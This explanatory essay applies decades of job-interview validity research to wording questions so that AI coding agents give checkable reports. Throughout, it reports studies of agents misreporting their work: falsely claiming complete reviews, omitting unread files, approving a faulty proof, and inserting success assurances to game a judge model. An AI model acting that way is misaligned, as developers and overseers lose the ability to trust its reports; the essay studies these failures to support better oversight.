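# Designing questions that make AI systems give checkable answers: lessons from research on job interviews

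## What makes an AI system's answer checkable

A checkable answer is one that a person or another AI system can show to be true or false using evidence outside the answer. Whether a question gets such an answer depends partly on its wording and partly on how someone scores the reply. Industrial psychologists have studied both in job interviews for decades, by comparing applicants' answers with their later job performance. People who use AI systems now have a related problem. When a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs programs with little supervision) finishes a job and writes a short account of it, somebody has to decide whether to rely on that account.

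In an invented example, a company's billing program prints the wrong date on invoices issued on the last day of a month. A coding agent edits the code, then runs 40 of the project's 52 automated tests, each of which compares one of the program's results with the expected result. It sees 38 pass and 2 fail, then reports, "Fixed and tested."

A developer who later learns these numbers will feel misled, but would struggle to say which word was false, because the agent did test something. "Fixed" might mean that it changed the faulty line, that month-end invoices now carry the right date, or that the whole billing program works. The two failures may have nothing to do with dates, and even a wrong date on next month's invoices would not prove the report false. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, follows the rule that a failure in later testing does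 not by itself count against a report about testing during development.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. They require the evidence to match a claim's object, conditions and state. In the invoice case, the evidence must cover the right part of the billing program, under the circumstances the agent describes, in the version it delivered. "Fixed and tested" specifies none of these, so no log entry can directly contradict it.

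A checkable version would be longer and less flattering: "I changed how the program dates invoices issued on the last day of a month. An invoice created on 31 January now shows 31 January instead of 1 February. After my last edit, I ran 40 of the 52 tests; 38 passed and 2 failed. I did not run the other 12. The test log lists every result."

### The parts of a checkable claim

A claim is checkable if it is specific enough that a named observation, which the checker can make with acceptable effort, would show it to be true or false. This definition has four parts: what the speaker asserts, what would refute it, where to look, and how much effort looking takes. A third failure, a log with 35 entries, or a run that predates the last edit would refute the claim about the 40 tests. The checker would look in the log, which might take a minute to read. Running the tests again might take ten.

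If someone deletes the log and the developer can't rerun the tests, the agent's sentence is no longer checkable, even though it is as specific as before. Research on automated fact-checking tends to use a looser definition of checkable. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey of that research, observes that work on detecting verifiable claims often looks for any assertion about the real world and ignores whether evidence is available. That makes sense for sorting a stream of posts before anyone has searched for evidence, but it is less useful to a developer who has to accept or reject a repair.

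A checkable claim can still be false. Yang and colleagues describe a real exchange in which a developer reported errors about missing database tables, and the agent added code and wrote that the change "ensures tables exist" before other programs look for them. The developer restarted the server and met the same errors, because the agent's routine was discarding every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The claim implied that the errors would stop, so one restart was enough to show it was false. "Fixed and tested" could be true without helping the developer confirm it. Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence, since the second kind may still turn out to be true.

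A checkable answer needs specific wording, but specific wording isn't enough. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) gives the example "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now", which contains names and an event but is about two cartoon characters, so no evidence could support or refute it. How much detail is enough is debatable. *AFaCTA* (2024), a method for labelling factual claims, counts "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because a fact-checker could consult university rankings. Under the definition above, the claim becomes checkable only once the speaker says which ranking and which year, because rankings may differ. The "ambiguous" category in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) fits the agent's report better. It covers statements that sound factual but omit details such as which technology, who acted or where.

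A hesitant "I think two tests failed" is as easy to check as a firm "two tests failed", so the confidence a speaker expresses, through tone or a stated probability, is separate from whether the answer is checkable. Tone does sway judges, though. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Advani in which language models acting as judges relied on surface signals such as confident closing language.

Whether a claim is important is separate from whether it is checkable. Fact-checkers call an important claim "check-worthy", and *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset for training detectors of such claims, bases the label on public significance, controversy, influence on decisions and the standing of the speaker. An agent's statement that it renamed a variable is checkable but hardly worth checking. Its statement that the billing program is ready for customers matters a great deal, but someone has to break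 it into smaller claims to check it.

### Why the cost of checking matters

The definition should include the effort of checking an answer because the judge often knows less than the system. Scalable oversight is the field's term for ways that people or weaker models can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed studying the problem before such systems existed by choosing tasks that human specialists can do but that unaided laypeople and current AI systems get wrong. In a first trial on exam questions and timed reading comprehension, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

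*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much work a full check can take. In the example, a developer trains a model to decide, from hundreds of pages of company records, which laws the company has broken. The model answers only yes or no for each law. To verify an answer directly, a legal expert would have to read all the pages, and this would produce only one training label.

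Some answers are easy to check even when they were hard to find. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a nineteenth-century claim about when certain functions can be reversed. The function fits into one social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. A mathematician can check it without understanding how the model searched, by computing one quantity, the Jacobian determinant, finding that it always equals −2, and confirming that the function sends several different points to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement.

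Most work products fall between the legal records and the counterexample, and a judge can check these by sampling. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule with J requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, an organiser who checks one at random has at least a 1/J chance of catching a fault. Sampling often misses faults when they are rare. Suppose the invoice agent had claimed that all 52 tests pass, when two fail. A developer who reruns one test at random catches the error about 4% of the time, and one who reruns ten different tests catches it about 35% of the time. A developer who read a complete log would catch it at once, so a claim should include where to look.

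Adding checks takes time and also makes it more likely that a human judge will reject a true claim by mistake. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the judge rejects a claim at the first failed check. If a judge carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, a true claim passes twenty checks only about two times in three. Zhang and colleagues also hold that a question that only asks for clarification supplies no evidence, though it can help the judge choose the next check.

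A judge could hand the checking to another AI system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the temptation to do so will grow, because the volume of work by AI agents rises with computing power while human attention does not. It warns that this can create false confidence, since a checker that fails in the same ways as the system it checks will pass exactly the errors that matter. Checking is also harder when the checker is less capable than that system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who found that success rates in four kinds of oversight game all fell as the supervised system grew stronger. Claims that a weak judge can settle by simple observation should suffer less from this problem, though that is an inference the games did not test.

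### The measures that interview researchers use

Interview researchers judge a question by whether the answers to it predict an outcome, such as later job performance. They call this outcome the criterion. Criterion-related validity is the correlation between raters' scores for the answers and the criterion.

The criterion can itself be faulty. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the professional society for industrial and organisational psychology, lists deficiency, where the criterion omits something that matters, and contamination, where it includes something irrelevant. For example, a supervisor who knows that an employee did brilliantly on the entrance test may rate that employee's work more highly as a result, making the test appear to predict performance better than it does. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991)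 treats the quality of the criterion as more important than the strength of the correlation in determining what a validity study implies.

Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation, and the interview validities in the next section use this scale. Suppose a firm hired all 200 of its applicants, ranked them by interview score and later by performance, and split both rankings in half. With a correlation of .30, about 60 of the 100 top interview scorers would be in the better half of performers, compared with about 50 if the correlation were 0. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, print a better-known table that gives a split of 65 to 35, but explain in a footnote that a figure near 60 is more accurate when both measures are continuous and are split at the middle. For comparison, they put the correlation between height and weight among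 American adults at .44.

Funder and Ozer think it is misleading to square a correlation of .30 and say that interviews "explain 9% of the variance", as many textbooks would. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the winnings is also twice as large (.8944 versus .4472). Squaring the correlations gives 80% and 20%, which makes the dime seem four times as important as the nickel.

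A correlation of .30 can help an employer who hires hundreds of people, because small gains add up. But it would be a poor reason to accept any single claim by an AI system, since 40 of the 100 top-scoring answers would belong in the worse half.

Interrater reliability is how closely different raters agree when they score the same answers. Raw agreement overstates it because raters agree on some answers by chance. If two judges each mark 90% of reports "honest" at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Judges who agreed on 90% of those reports would score (.90 − .82) / (1 − .82), or about .44. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected figure. Even high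 agreement doesn't make the ratings correct. Two developers who both believe the report "Fixed and tested" agree perfectly, even if checking the log shows that they trusted it too much.

### From the interview to the AI system

The parts of an interview have counterparts when someone questions an AI system.

| | Job interview | Questioning an AI system | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Applicant | AI system | Coding agent |
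| Question | Interviewer's question | Prompt | "What did you test?" |
| Rater | Interviewer or panel | Human or model acting as judge | Developer |
| Criterion | Later job performance | Recorded behaviour or outcome | Test log and printed invoices |

The comparison between interviewing job applicants and questioning AI systems is an analogy, and no experiment appears to have tested whether the interview findings as a whole apply to AI systems. Even the correlation means something different. Interview researchers compute it across many applicants. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model psychometrics* that psychological tests typically need a large sample of test takers, whereas an AI benchmark can evaluate a single model, in which case any correlation has to be computed across that model's separate answers.

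An AI system can also answer the same question many times. It normally picks each word at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so a judge can collect twenty answers and see whether they agree, although they may all share one mistake. Guan and colleagues have the checker save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. An interviewer can't do this with a job applicant, who remembers earlier questions. The method fails if a dishonest model can keep notes in storage that the checker does not rewind.

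Software can log what an AI system does, while an interviewer rarely has a record of what the applicant did in a previous job. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used logs as the criterion. They compared each agent's final response with the files that had reached it, so they didn't have to guess the agent's intentions. Logs can be deficient criteria too. The researchers counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it had appeared, a deliberately lenient rule that cannot show whether the agent read the rest.

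The last difference favours the model. Applicants can rehearse, but developers can train a model on the same questions that will later test it, by accident or on purpose, and its score may then reflect memorised answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores drastically. Training can also fit a model to the judge that scores it. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict a software tool's output, began to insert assurances of success into its predictions. The judge's scores rose, but the predictions became no more accurate.

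## How well structured interviews predict performance

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers by rules the employer set in advance. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask and how to judge the replies. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, count twelve meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and report that they consistently favour structured interviews. The size of the advantage is less settled. In 1988 Wiesner and Cronshaw estimated a validity of .63 for structured interviews and .20 for unstructured ones, while a 2013 reanalysis of other data put unstructured interviews ahead. Both teams corrected the raw correlations before comparing them, and much of the disagreement in this field is about those corrections.

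### The components of structure

Campion, Palmer and Campion (1997) listed 15 components of interview structure. Seven concern content (what happens during the questioning) and eight concern evaluation (how interviewers reach a score). Levashina and colleagues reviewed 103 articles from 1997 to 2010, which described 104 interviews, and recorded which components each interview had.

| Component | Group | Share of the 104 interviews |
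|---|---|---|
| Base questions on a job analysis | Content | 71% |
| Ask every applicant the same questions | Content | 74% |
| Limit prompts and follow-up questions | Content | 27% |
| Use better types of question | Content | 78% |
| Hold a longer interview or ask more questions | Content | 19% |
| Control ancillary information | Content | 17% |
| Take no questions from the applicant until afterwards | Content | 6% |
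| Rate each answer, or use several scales | Evaluation | 71% |
| Use anchored rating scales | Evaluation | 66% |
| Take detailed notes | Evaluation | 19% |
| Use several interviewers | Evaluation | 45% |
| Keep the same interviewers for all applicants | Evaluation | 13% |
| Don't discuss applicants between interviews | Evaluation | 4% |
| Train the interviewers | Evaluation | 52% |
| Combine ratings statistically | Evaluation | 11% |

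A job analysis is a study of what the job requires. "Better types of question" include questions about past behaviour and imagined situations. Ancillary information is anything the interviewer learns about the applicant from outside the interview, such as a test score. An anchored scale illustrates its points with descriptions or sample answers. Combining ratings statistically means using a formula instead of the interviewer's overall impression.

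The average interview had 5.74 of the 15 components. This may be an undercount, because the researchers could record only what each article described. One article stated that its interview had 11 components but described only seven of them.

"Structured" therefore covers many combinations of components. An employer may fix the questions but let interviewers score by instinct, or fix the scoring but let them choose the questions. Huffcutt and Arthur (1994), whose meta-analysis also favoured structured interviews, defined structure more simply, as a limit on the interviewer's discretion over questions and scoring. Levashina and colleagues leave open whether six components are enough and how much each additional one adds. Someone who designs questions for an AI system can't tell from these studies which component made the interviews better at predicting performance.

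### What the pooled studies found

The best-known collection of interview studies is *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994). It includes 245 correlations from 86,311 people, but most of those people were in studies of how well people did in training. Only 160 of the correlations, from 25,244 people, concern job performance. Among these, structured interview scores correlated .24 with performance on average, and unstructured interview scores .18. After two corrections, the figures rose to .44 and .33. Structure made no such difference in predicting training results, where the corrected figures for job-related interviews were .34 with structure and .36 without.

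Even the unstructured interviews in this collection had to end in a numerical rating, because researchers needed a number to correlate with job performance. McDaniel and colleagues suspect that the short, casual conversations common in business predict performance less well than the .33 they found for unstructured interviews.

Structure may help by making scores more reliable. When several raters sat in on the same interview, their ratings correlated .84 on average if the interview was structured and .68 if it was not. Both figures overstate reliability because the raters heard the same answers. Conway gave McDaniel's team 41 coefficients from studies in which two interviewers met each applicant on separate occasions, and these averaged only .52.

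McDaniel and colleagues used the difference between these averages to work out where the inconsistency comes from. About 19% of the variation in interview scores reflects disagreement between people who watched the same interview, and another 29% arises because applicants answer differently from one occasion to the next. Adding raters to the room can reduce only the 19%, which may be one reason panels did not do better than single interviewers. Structured interviews had a corrected validity of .38 with a panel and .46 with one interviewer. However, these figures come from different studies, and employers may use panels for jobs in which performance is harder to predict.

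### How a correlation of .25 becomes .41

An employer wants to know how well an interview would pick out good workers from all the applicants, but researchers usually have only supervisors' ratings of the people who got the job. Suppose those people's interview scores correlate .25 with their ratings.

Supervisors' ratings are noisy. If two supervisors rate the same employees, their ratings might correlate only .60, and this noise weakens the ratings' correlation with anything else. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so an observed correlation of .25 becomes .25 / √.60 = .32. This estimates how well the interview would predict ratings without that noise. Some researchers prefer a reliability of .52, which would give .35.

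Range restriction calls for another correction. If a firm hires only applicants who score at least 8 out of 10, nobody finds out how the applicants who scored 3 would have worked. The scores of the people hired lie close together, and this hides much of the relationship between score and performance. Suppose their scores have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, that is .75 of the standard deviation among all applicants. Let U be the inverse of that ratio, 1/.75 = 1.33, and let r be the correlation of .32. If the firm hired on interview scores alone, the corrected correlation is:

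U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²) = .41

The estimate is now nearly two thirds higher than .25, the observed correlation between the interviewers' scores and the actual ratings. The higher figure may be right for an employer choosing among all applicants, but it doesn't mean that the scores tracked the ratings any more closely.

Correcting for noise would matter less if performance were measured from a test log, because two people counting the failed tests should get the same number. Range restriction could still arise with AI systems. For example, a developer who tries a question only on models that have already passed a round of safety tests may see little difference between good and bad answers.

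### Why Sackett's team lowered the estimates

For two decades, the standard figures came from a summary by Schmidt and Hunter (1998), which put the validity of structured interviews at .51 and of unstructured ones at .38. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered these to .42 and .19. They accept the correction formula for range restriction but object to the numbers researchers had put into it.

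To calculate U, researchers need to know how widely the scores of all applicants varied. They can get this from a predictive study, in which they interview applicants and measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, they interview people who already work for the firm, so there are no applicant scores. McDaniel and colleagues found usable ratios for only 14 studies, and their main estimates apply the average of those ratios, .68, to the whole collection.

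Sackett and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the restriction in concurrent studies, because the firm didn't use the interview under study to hire those employees. When a firm hires the top half of its applicants on interview scores alone, the standard deviation of the scores falls to .60 of its original value. But if the firm hired on a different measure that correlates .50 with the interview, the standard deviation of the interview scores would fall only to .90, even if it took just the top 30%. A correlation of .50 is about the highest they could find between selection methods. In the example above, a ratio of .90 would raise the correlation of .32 to about .35 instead of .41.

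Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimated that about 80% of the validation studies in meta-analyses of selection methods are concurrent. They therefore did not correct for range restriction in studies known to be concurrent, or in collections that did not separate concurrent from predictive studies. They preferred a small underestimate of validity to a possibly large overestimate.

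The new figures also depend on newer data. Sackett and colleagues combined part of McDaniel's collection with a 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and others, which found observed correlations of .36 for structured interviews and .13 for unstructured ones. That gap is much wider than the one between McDaniel's .24 and .18. Only 10 of the 91 studies in the 2014 analysis's main comparisons had appeared in McDaniel's. Sackett's team used only the studies from McDaniel's collection in which supervisors rated employees for research purposes. This left nine correlations for unstructured interviews, so the figure of .19 comes mostly from the 2014 data.

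The validity of structured interviews also varies widely around the average of .42. Sackett and colleagues reported a standard deviation of .19 in 2023, which implies that validity is below .18 in about one setting in ten. For unstructured interviews, validity would be below −.01 in about one setting in ten, where higher scores no longer go with better work. A summary published by SIOP gives this variation as a reason to study which ways of developing, running and scoring interviews work best.

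Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), in *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, looked separately at the different qualities that interviews try to measure. Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us* (2024) reports that the study covered more than 30,000 people and that its main result was 9% of the variance in job performance. That equals a correlation of .30 (the square root of .09), which lies between Sackett's two estimates. The same correlation is behind the 60–40 split in the earlier hiring example, though the headline makes it sound like a failure.

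### The critics and the reply

In 2023 researchers led by In-Sue Oh objected that a lack of data on range restriction is no evidence that restriction is absent. They pointed out that restriction varies by selection method. The ratio of the restricted to the unrestricted standard deviation tends to be around .90 for personality tests but around .70 for tests of cognitive ability. They also cited older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar observed correlations. If predictive studies had much more restriction, their correlations should have been lower. This argument has some force, although the two designs also differ in other ways, such as whether the people tested are trying to get the job or already have it.

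The critics would use national data to estimate the missing spread of applicants' scores. A researcher could take the spread among applicants across the whole workforce and reduce it by about 10%, because people who apply for one kind of job resemble each other more than applicants in general do. This works best for published tests that thousands of people have taken, but an interview written for a single job has no national data to adjust.

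In their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's team denied advising against correction in general. They support it when a researcher has the necessary information. Their argument concerned meta-analyses, where the original studies often don't report how firms hired their employees.

The dispute affects the estimate of .42 less than its tone suggests. Sackett and colleagues also calculated the largest average range restriction they consider plausible. They assumed that firms hired only the top 5% of applicants, using a measure that correlates .50 with the method under study, and that the method has a reliability of .80. Under those assumptions, a validity of .42 would rise to about .47. It would rise much further only if many firms had already used a close copy of the interview to choose the employees whom researchers later studied.

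### How much of the gap remains

Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013) had already argued for a larger correction in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*. They reanalysed McDaniel's data and kept the average ratio of .68, but used a formula for indirect range restriction, where the firm hired on something other than the interview score.

The formula treats structured and unstructured interviews differently because unstructured interviews are less reliable. An interview score reflects both the applicant's real qualities and random error. When a firm hires on other evidence, it narrows the range of real qualities but does not change the random error. If much of the spread in scores is error, the real qualities must have narrowed a lot to bring the total spread down to .68. Using reliability estimates from a 1995 meta-analysis by Conway, Jako and Goodman, Oh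 and colleagues calculated that the spread of real qualities had fallen to .60 for structured interviews and .49 for unstructured ones. Unstructured interviews therefore received the larger correction, and the observed correlations of .27 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones both became .56.

Oh and colleagues then adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of weak results to go unpublished, using a method called trim and fill. The method plots each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so if the plot has too few weak results, the method adds imaginary studies to balance it. It added 19 studies to the 106 on structured interviews and none to the 39 on unstructured ones. The estimate for structured interviews fell to .45, below the .56 for unstructured ones. They present this adjustment as a test of how fragile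 the result is, since nobody can confirm that the 19 missing studies exist.

| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, observed | .24 | .18 |
| McDaniel and colleagues, corrected for noisy ratings and direct range restriction | .44 | .33 |
| Oh and colleagues, corrected for noisy ratings and indirect range restriction | .56 | .56 |
| Oh and colleagues, also adjusted for publication bias | .45 | .56 |
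| Sackett and colleagues, newer data added and little correction for range restriction | .42 | .19 |

The tie at .56 depends on using a ratio of .68, which Sackett's team considers too severe for concurrent studies. Oh and colleagues report that, on average, 73% of the correlations they analysed came either from concurrent studies or from studies in which interviewers could see other test scores. Repeating their calculation with a ratio of .90 gives about .41 for structured interviews and .34 for unstructured ones, a gap of .07. The gap between Sackett's two figures is much larger, at .23, and most of it comes from the 2014 data.

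A designer can reasonably expect structured interviews to predict performance somewhat better than unstructured ones, but should not count on structure doubling the validity. Oh and colleagues also suggest why unstructured interviews might compare well with structured ones. Their scores correlate more strongly with general mental ability, which itself predicts performance. A free conversation may therefore reveal something useful that fixed questions miss.

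### What standardisation buys with an AI system

Levashina and colleagues exclude written interviews from their review because they consider them closer to written tests. People often question AI systems in writing, so what follows is an inference from the interview research.

Fixed questions make applicants comparable. A slightly confusing question confuses everybody, so the ranking may still hold. A developer who questions a single AI system has no one to compare it with. If the wording happens to draw out a boastful answer, the developer may mistake an effect of the wording for a property of the system. Comparing two systems doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same wording may affect one more than the other. The paraphrasing studies that Kearns cites show how large the effect of wording can be.

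Repeating a question word for word averages out the randomness in how a model picks its words, but not the effect of the question's wording. Using several fixed wordings can average out both. In an invented example, a developer estimates how often a model reports its test results accurately. The choice of wording typically moves the estimate by 6 percentage points, and the randomness of a single run by 4. Twelve runs with one wording leave a typical error of √(6² + 4²/12), or about 6.1 points. Splitting the twelve runs evenly among four wordings reduces it to √(6²/4 + 4²/12), or about 3.2 points.

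Interview researchers have found a similar benefit from averaging. Oh and colleagues cite a calculation by Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004) that the average of three or four unstructured interviews is about as valid as one structured interview. Averaging helps because it raises reliability. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, if one interview has reliability r, the average of k comparable interviews has reliability k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). The figures Oh and colleagues use imply that reliability among the people hired is about .37 for an unstructured interview and .65 for a structured one. Averaging three unstructured interviews raises reliability to .64, and averaging four raises it to .70.

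The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all four wordings encourage the model to sound successful, their average will be too high, even if it is precise. The wordings must also be versions of the same question. Averaging the answers to "Which tests did you run after your last edit?" and "Is the program ready?" would be meaningless because they are different questions. The developer should settle the wordings before seeing any answers, use all of them with every system, and report the result for each as well as the average. If the results differ more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, a score from any single wording is unreliable.

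In McDaniel's collection, interviews had a corrected validity of .26 when the interviewer could see the applicant's cognitive test scores and .45 when the interviewer could not. McDaniel and colleagues call this tentative, because for 94 of the 160 correlations they didn't know whether the interviewer had seen the scores. Hiding a model's name and benchmark results from the judge who scores its answers would still be an easy precaution.

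A developer who has to judge a single report can word a question in several ways to expose contradictions. In the invoice case from the previous section, the developer could ask the coding agent how many of the 52 tests it ran after its last edit, and separately ask which tests it left out. If the agent says it ran all 52 but also names twelve it left out, at least one answer is false, and the developer knows what to look for in the log. If the answers agree, the log is still worth checking, because the agent may have made the same mistake twice.

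## Questions about what the system has done

A past-behaviour question, such as "Tell me about a time when you had to deal with an angry customer", asks about a particular occasion. "How do you deal with angry customers?" invites a general answer such as "I stay calm and listen", which almost any applicant could give. The reasoning behind past-behaviour questions is that people tend to repeat their behaviour, so what someone did in a similar situation is a good guide to what they will do next. In 1982 the psychologist Tom Janz published an early comparison of interviews built around such questions with unstructured ones.

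An answer about a particular occasion is also easier to check. No single event would refute "I stay calm and listen". But if the applicant says, "Last March a customer shouted at me about a late delivery, and I refunded the postage", a former manager might remember the incident or find the refund in the accounts. Interviewers rarely have such records. Brosy, Bangerter and Ribeiro note in *Encouraging the production of narrative responses to past-behaviour interview questions* that recruiters see detailed stories as hard to fake, so detail can make an applicant seem more credible even when nobody checks it.

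Recruiters often use the mnemonic STAR (situation, task, action, result) to judge whether a story is complete. In the delivery example, the situation is the late parcel and the angry customer, the task is to settle the complaint, the action is the refund, and the result might be that the customer ordered again. An applicant who describes the parcel at length but never mentions the refund has left out what the employer most needs to hear.

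### How often applicants tell a story

Researchers who study these interviews count an answer as a story only if it describes a single past episode, with its events in order. They call a generic account a pseudo-story. Brosy and colleagues give as one example "I usually organize my time by setting priorities."

In *Storytelling in the Selection Interview?*, Bangerter, Corvalan and Cavin analysed interviews with 62 applicants for a research assistant job. Each applicant answered four past-behaviour questions, and the interviewer never prompted for more. Only 23% of the answers were stories. The rest were pseudo-stories, brief examples, opinions or descriptions of the applicant's own character. Recruiters looked more favourably on applicants who told stories or pseudo-stories, so an applicant could make a better impression without describing any event that someone could check.

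Nearly all of those applicants were students, who may have had few work stories. Brosy and colleagues therefore recorded 80 interviews at two organisations in French-speaking Switzerland, where applicants had an average of 13 years of work experience. Recruiters asked 42 past-behaviour questions, and applicants answered 21 of them with a story. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, but even at 65%, about a third of answers would not describe a specific event.

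Brosy and colleagues then tested two remedies in simulated interviews with students, who could win a cash prize for the best performance. In the first experiment, the interviewer followed up incomplete answers from half of the students with prompts such as "Can you give me an example of a situation?", using at most two per question. Among the 29 prompted students whose answers the researchers analysed, the share of answers containing a story rose from 62% to 85%, and the share describing a result rose from 22% to 59%. The other students had no second turn to speak, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from what the interviewer asked and how much from the extra chance to answer.

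Telling applicants in advance what to expect worked less well. In the first experiment, students who learned five minutes beforehand that they would have to describe specific behaviour told no more stories than the others. In a second experiment, 83 students got ten minutes and more help. One group learned which four competencies the questions would cover. Another also read an explanation of past-behaviour questions and watched a video of a good answer. Both groups gave about one fewer pseudo-story over the four questions than students who were told nothing, but they didn't reliably tell more stories.

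The students' comments suggest why. After the interview, each watched a recording and wrote down what they had been thinking. About 60% mentioned trouble finding an example or choosing between two, and 24% mentioned inventing or embellishing one. "I can't find an example – I make up an example", one wrote. These students knew what kind of answer the interviewer wanted but had no suitable example. Asking for a specific event can therefore lead respondents to invent one, especially if the question doesn't let them say that no such event took place.

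Applicants' storytelling does not seem to depend much on having an interviewer present. Germanier (2025), in *Applicants’ storytelling in behavioral interviews*, compared face-to-face interviews with interviews in which applicants record answers to preset questions on video. What applicants said was mostly comparable, and the two formats predicted job performance about equally well. This gives some reason to think that past-behaviour questions can work without live conversation, although the study tested people rather than AI systems.

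### Comparing agents' reports with their logs

A vague answer from a coding agent is less justified, because much of the log of its work is still in the model's context when it writes its report. Anyone who questions the agent can check its answer against that log.

Smyth and colleagues built their test, OverclaimBench, around this comparison. They gave agents five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service, checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and deciding whether a payments program was ready for release. The jobs involved between 100 and 519 files, all of which the proprietary models could handle at once. In the instructions, the researchers put no pressure on the agents to lie and asked them to report how they had scoped their review. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs.

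In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The researchers sorted the reports from these 774 incomplete reviews into three groups. In 52.8% of the reports, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5%, it neither claimed this nor mentioned the unread files. It admitted that the review was partial in only 19.6%.

A report can mislead through a false claim or an omission, and counting only one of these can change which model looks more honest. When Grok-4.6 had left files unread, it falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its reports, the lowest rate of any model, but it did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. It admitted the gap in the remaining 24.4%. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the other 41.0%. A checker who only compares a report's statements with the log will catch Opus's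 false claims but miss most of Grok's misleading reports. To catch omissions, the checker also has to know what the report should have contained.

Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the material, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Those that admitted a partial review missed 76.8%, but they had warned the reader to look further.

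An agent can read a file without checking it. In a follow-up to the proof-review job, the researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. A log would show that the model had opened the file, but not that its report misstated the contents.

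Smyth and colleagues also tried requiring the agents to share the work with subagents, additional copies of a model that each handle part of a job. In 600 runs without subagents, six models produced 342 incomplete reviews, of which 80.7% were misleading. In 600 runs with subagents, they produced 195 incomplete reviews, of which 93.8% were misleading. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. A developer could expect fewer misleading reports, but an incomplete review would be even less likely to come with a warning.

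These rates come from demanding tasks, which the researchers designed to require thorough reading after simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates would probably be lower for an agent with three short files to read. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly by running them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against that model.

### How much a report leaves out

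Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied what coding agents leave out when they report on ordinary work. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents, and matched each claim in an agent's final message to the action it described. Across 5,115 sessions, the final messages left out an average of 90.6% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the final message alone, it scored about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

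The 90.6% sounds worse than it is, partly because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A typical session contained 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so the report could cover at most about 7% of the actions. If an agent wrote "I edited all twelve invoice templates", that would count as one action even if the log contained twelve. Most readers also wouldn't want a list of 59 actions. A report can leave out nearly everything and still be useful, provided it includes whatever would change the reader's decision. In the invoice case from the first section, the report should mention the 12 tests the agent did not run, but probably not the order in which it opened files.

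Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports resemble what agents planned more than what they did. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They took the share of the report's steps that appeared in order in the plan and subtracted the share that appeared in order in the log. Suppose the invoice agent planned to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but instead read it and edited it twice. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan and two match the log, so the score is 3/3 − 2/3, or about .33.

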